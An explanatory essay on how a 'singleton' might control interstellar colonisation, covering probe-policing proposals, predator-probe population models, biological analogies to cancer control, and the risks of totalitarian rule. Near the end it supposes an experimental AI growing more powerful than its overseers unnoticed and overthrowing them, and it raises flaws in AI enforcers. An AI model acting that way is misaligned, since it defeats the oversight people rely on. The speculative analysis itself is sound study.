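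A singleton can take forms other than dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, and a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. Instead of eliminating everyone who cared only about growth, a singleton could let them trade and do useful work, provided they didn't take over the resources that supported everybody else.

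Bostrom thinks a singleton could keep control across the Galaxy by giving every group of colonists a basic desire to obey its laws. Those laws would require the colonists to pass this desire on to their successors and to improve their methods of checking as technology advanced.

The checks would have to be extremely reliable. If colonists settled 250 billion stars and each colony had a one-in-a-billion chance of ever breaking away, about 250 would do so. Even at one in a trillion, there would be a 22% chance of at least one breakaway. Error-correcting codes might prevent random copying mistakes this reliably, but nobody knows how to be as sure that a colony won't slowly reinterpret the law. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone settling space until it had solved such problems.

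### When it becomes too late

Hanson argues that there is a limited window for imposing this kind of control. It opens when competitive interstellar colonisation becomes possible and starts to close once innovation near Earth slows, because forces sent after colonists who broke the rules would then have no technological advantage over them.

The table shows how far pursuers would have to travel to catch colonists with a 100-year head start, if neither group stopped on the way.

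| Colonists' speed (share of light speed) | Pursuers' speed | Distance at which the pursuers catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 101 light years |
| 90% | 99% | 990 light years |
| 98% | 99% | 9,700 light years |
| 99% | 99% | Never |

Colonists who stopped to build more ships would be easier to catch, but each stop would also give the pursuers more ships to chase. Once enough colonists with different goals were far enough away and moving fast enough, threats and rewards from the centre would have little effect on them.

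Governments would lose touch with their colonies even without a chase. Historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months, the sailing time from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star would take about 17 times as long.

*Governments might prefer bringing resources back* suggests that a government in the Solar System might prefer to gather resources from other stars and bring them home rather than found colonies it couldn't rule. But if it used self-replicating machines to gather them, it would still have to control the machines.

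Forethought's *A Nightwatchman on Every Probe* proposes that every probe sent to found a colony carry a superintelligent AI to police a short list of rules. The AI would remain more powerful than anyone else in the colony and would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the AI on board. The colonists could otherwise govern themselves. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

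Forethought argues that such an enforcer would be necessary even if every star were easy to defend. One colony might waste resources in a race for territory, or carry out an experiment that destroyed everything around it. It might also create enormous suffering within its borders, where a strong defence would keep rescuers out. The enforcer could also make trade safer, since a civilisation in Andromeda could otherwise break a contract with Earth and profit from the breach for more than two million years before anyone here found out.

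The enforcers would create a new danger, because a flaw in their design could affect every colony. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If all the colonies use the same design, there is a 1% chance that every enforcer is flawed. If they use ten independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6%, but each flaw affects only a tenth of the colonies. Using several designs is therefore safer if the damage stays local, but more dangerous if one rogue colony could destroy all the others.

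### How bodies police their cells

Living things had to solve a similar problem long before governments existed. In a 1995 book, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described the major transitions in evolution, in which entities that had reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. For example, single cells gave rise to animals, and solitary insects to colonies. But a part can often still gain by reproducing at the expense of the whole.

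A human body has about 30 trillion cells and several ways of suppressing competition among them. They all descend from one fertilised egg, so they start with almost identical genes. Most can divide only a limited number of times. A cell with damage it can't repair may destroy itself, a process called apoptosis. Cancer develops when a line of cells escapes these controls and multiplies.

Stronger controls on cancer can support a larger body. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that helps make damaged cells self-destruct, while humans have one. An elephant has far more cells that could turn cancerous than a human does, yet cancer kills about 5% of elephants, compared with 11% to 25% of people. The extra copies of TP53 are probably part of the reason.

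Members of a group can also police one another. Honeybee workers lay about 7% of their colony's male eggs, but other workers eat nearly all of these, so only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

A civilisation could copy these methods. It could start each colony from a verified copy of its original design, as an animal starts from a single cell, so that changes in one colony would not pass to the next. It could also limit how many times a machine can copy itself and have neighbouring colonies inspect one another.

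A civilisation would find it harder to contain its failures than a body would, though, because a breakaway colony can leave, whereas most cancers die with the body they grow in. A better comparison is a cancer that spreads between dogs during mating. Its cells all descend from one dog that died thousands of years ago.

Using major transitions to predict a singleton also has a problem. Tyler's *The Second Superintelligence* extends the trend from cells to animals and insect societies until a single organism includes all living things and has no competitors. But animals evolved good defences against cancer because those with poor defences left fewer offspring. A singleton would have no rivals, so selection among singletons could not improve its policing. It would have to design effective policing in advance or learn from failures that it survived.

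### Predatory and faulty probes

Self-replicating probes could escape control in a similar way to cancer cells. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, modelled what would happen if some probes mutated into predators that took others apart for materials. He simulated 500 stars, with probes of both types travelling between them. Leaving out that travel, the equations at each star are

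dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − aRP

dP/dt = cRP − dP

Here R is the number of ordinary probes, P is the number of predators, and K is the number of ordinary probes the star could support. Ordinary probes copy themselves at rate b and predators die at rate d, while a and c describe how predation reduces the number of ordinary probes and increases the number of predators.

In Forgan's main example, a star could support 20,000 ordinary probes. The populations of ordinary probes and predators rise and fall in cycles of about nine million years, but the swings shrink over time. If no probes travelled between stars, the populations at a star would settle at about 1,000 ordinary probes and 430 predators, according to his equations. The predators would therefore remove 95% of the ordinary probes but never all of them, because predators starve when their prey becomes scarce. Forgan concludes that predators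 can't explain why we have seen no probes.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object that mutant predators could probably still mine asteroids. They therefore add a term AP to the second equation, where A is the rate at which predators multiply by mining. If A is greater than the predators' death rate, d, they keep multiplying even with no prey left. Once there are enough predators, they destroy ordinary probes faster than the probes can copy themselves, and the original type dies out. The mutants then spread about as fast as the originals would have.

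This is a serious loss of control, since the builders' probes would still fill the Galaxy but might no longer do what the builders wanted. Later mutants could also replace the predators.

One possible safeguard is a kill code, which would disable any probe that no longer recognised the others as its own kind. Chen and colleagues compare it to apoptosis but advise against it. If the same system controlled both recognition and mining, a single mutation might damage both and produce predators that could feed only on the original probes. The two types would then limit each other's numbers, as in Forgan's model, and the total population would stop growing exponentially.

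That advice suits builders who want as many probes as possible, whatever those probes become. Builders who care more about control might prefer predators that depend on the original probes, because at least some of the originals would survive.

Distance would also limit predators. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that predators have to stop and copy themselves just as their prey do. In an infinite space, predators that appeared behind the frontier could not overtake it in every direction, so the original probes would stay ahead. But in a galaxy the frontier eventually reaches the edge, and the predators could then catch up.

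Some writers suggest that civilisations would recognise such dangers and refuse to build self-replicating probes. Forgan doubts that a ban would work, because civilisations are rarely united, and advanced technology might let a few individuals build a probe illegally.

Probes might instead break down before they got far. Kowald (2015), in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres*, argues that small manufacturing errors would build up as each machine made the next, even if the software were copied perfectly. Suppose each generation works 5% less well than the one before, and probes can no longer copy themselves once they fall to 10% of their original quality. If stars are five light years apart, the expansion ends after about 45 generations, or 225 light years. In Kowald's example, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take 114,000.

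Kowald accepts that engineers could prevent this, as living cells do, but thinks they wouldn't bother. More accurate machines would take longer to build, and designers who lived for at most a few thousand years would have little interest in distant stars. It is hard to believe that every civilisation would make this choice, especially any run by machines that don't age. A single civilisation that built accurate probes would spread much farther than all the others. Probes could also check their parts against a physical standard, such as a wavelength of light, instead of relying on the accuracy of the probes that built them.

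A deliberate version of Kowald's limit might be more useful. If builders designed probes to stop copying themselves after 45 generations, a runaway lineage would eventually die out. But selection would strongly favour any mutant probe that lost the limit. Similarly, human cells can usually divide only 40 to 60 times, but roughly nine in ten cancers get round this by switching on an enzyme called telomerase.

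### The dangers of control

A government powerful enough to prevent all this would itself be dangerous. Hobbes wanted an all-powerful monarch to keep the peace. On Earth, the subjects of such a monarch might escape abroad or get help from another country, but the subjects of a singleton could do neither, because there would be no other country.

Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its citizens and rulers would have no example of a better society, and it could stop developing without falling behind a rival. He thought that "stagnation could easily increase stability", because officials would find it easier to prevent all change than to work out which changes threatened them. If rulers stopped ageing, or handed power to an AI with fixed goals, people might no longer be able to count on a tyrant's death for relief.

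Deudney also warns that expansion into space could lead to totalitarian government on Earth and beyond it. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, takes this risk seriously but argues that it may be possible to reduce it. He quotes Alexander Hamilton's advice that a constitution should provide for the likely needs of future ages as well as those of the present. Doing so would be far harder for a constitution that had to last a billion years, because its drafters would have no comparable experience to learn from.

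Forethought tries to reduce the danger by giving its enforcers very few powers. They could switch themselves off once colonists had settled every reachable star and the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies. Until then, they might have to monitor every large factory and a great deal of computing. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that the enforcers would keep to their narrow task.

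Having no rivals could either increase or reduce a singleton's exploration. It wouldn't need to guard its borders, which could free a large share of its resources for research, but it also wouldn't need to match anyone else's discoveries.

A singleton would also have good reason to fear some research, because an experiment might produce a weapon or a kind of mind that could overthrow it. Bostrom replies that it could permit experiments and intervene later if they went wrong. This would work for a new style of government on one planet, which might take decades to cause trouble. It would be less reassuring if the experiment were an AI that could become more powerful than the singleton before anyone noticed.

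A central government might also stop expansion for fear of losing control. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a future world government to regulate competition, population and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo these policies, so the government might ban interstellar colonisation. A single group that escaped and kept expanding could defeat the ban, and one commenter noted that people escape even from North Korea.

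A successful ban would leave a civilisation weak if it ever met outsiders who had kept expanding. Hanson thinks humanity's descendants would meet such outsiders in roughly a billion years, which is probably too far away to worry the officials who impose the ban. Carlsmith thinks life may be so rare that nobody else is within reach, but he accepts that, if he is wrong, a civilisation that had limited its own growth could lose to outsiders or end up in an arms race with them.

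Controlled expansion would be safer in this respect than a ban. Forethought's enforcers would let colonists settle new stars, and they might collect taxes for a common defence against aliens. But rules against wasteful racing could still let faster outsiders claim more territory, and no agreement among the colonists would bind civilisations that began elsewhere. Two singletons that met would have no authority above them and would find it as hard as any other rivals to trust each other's promises.
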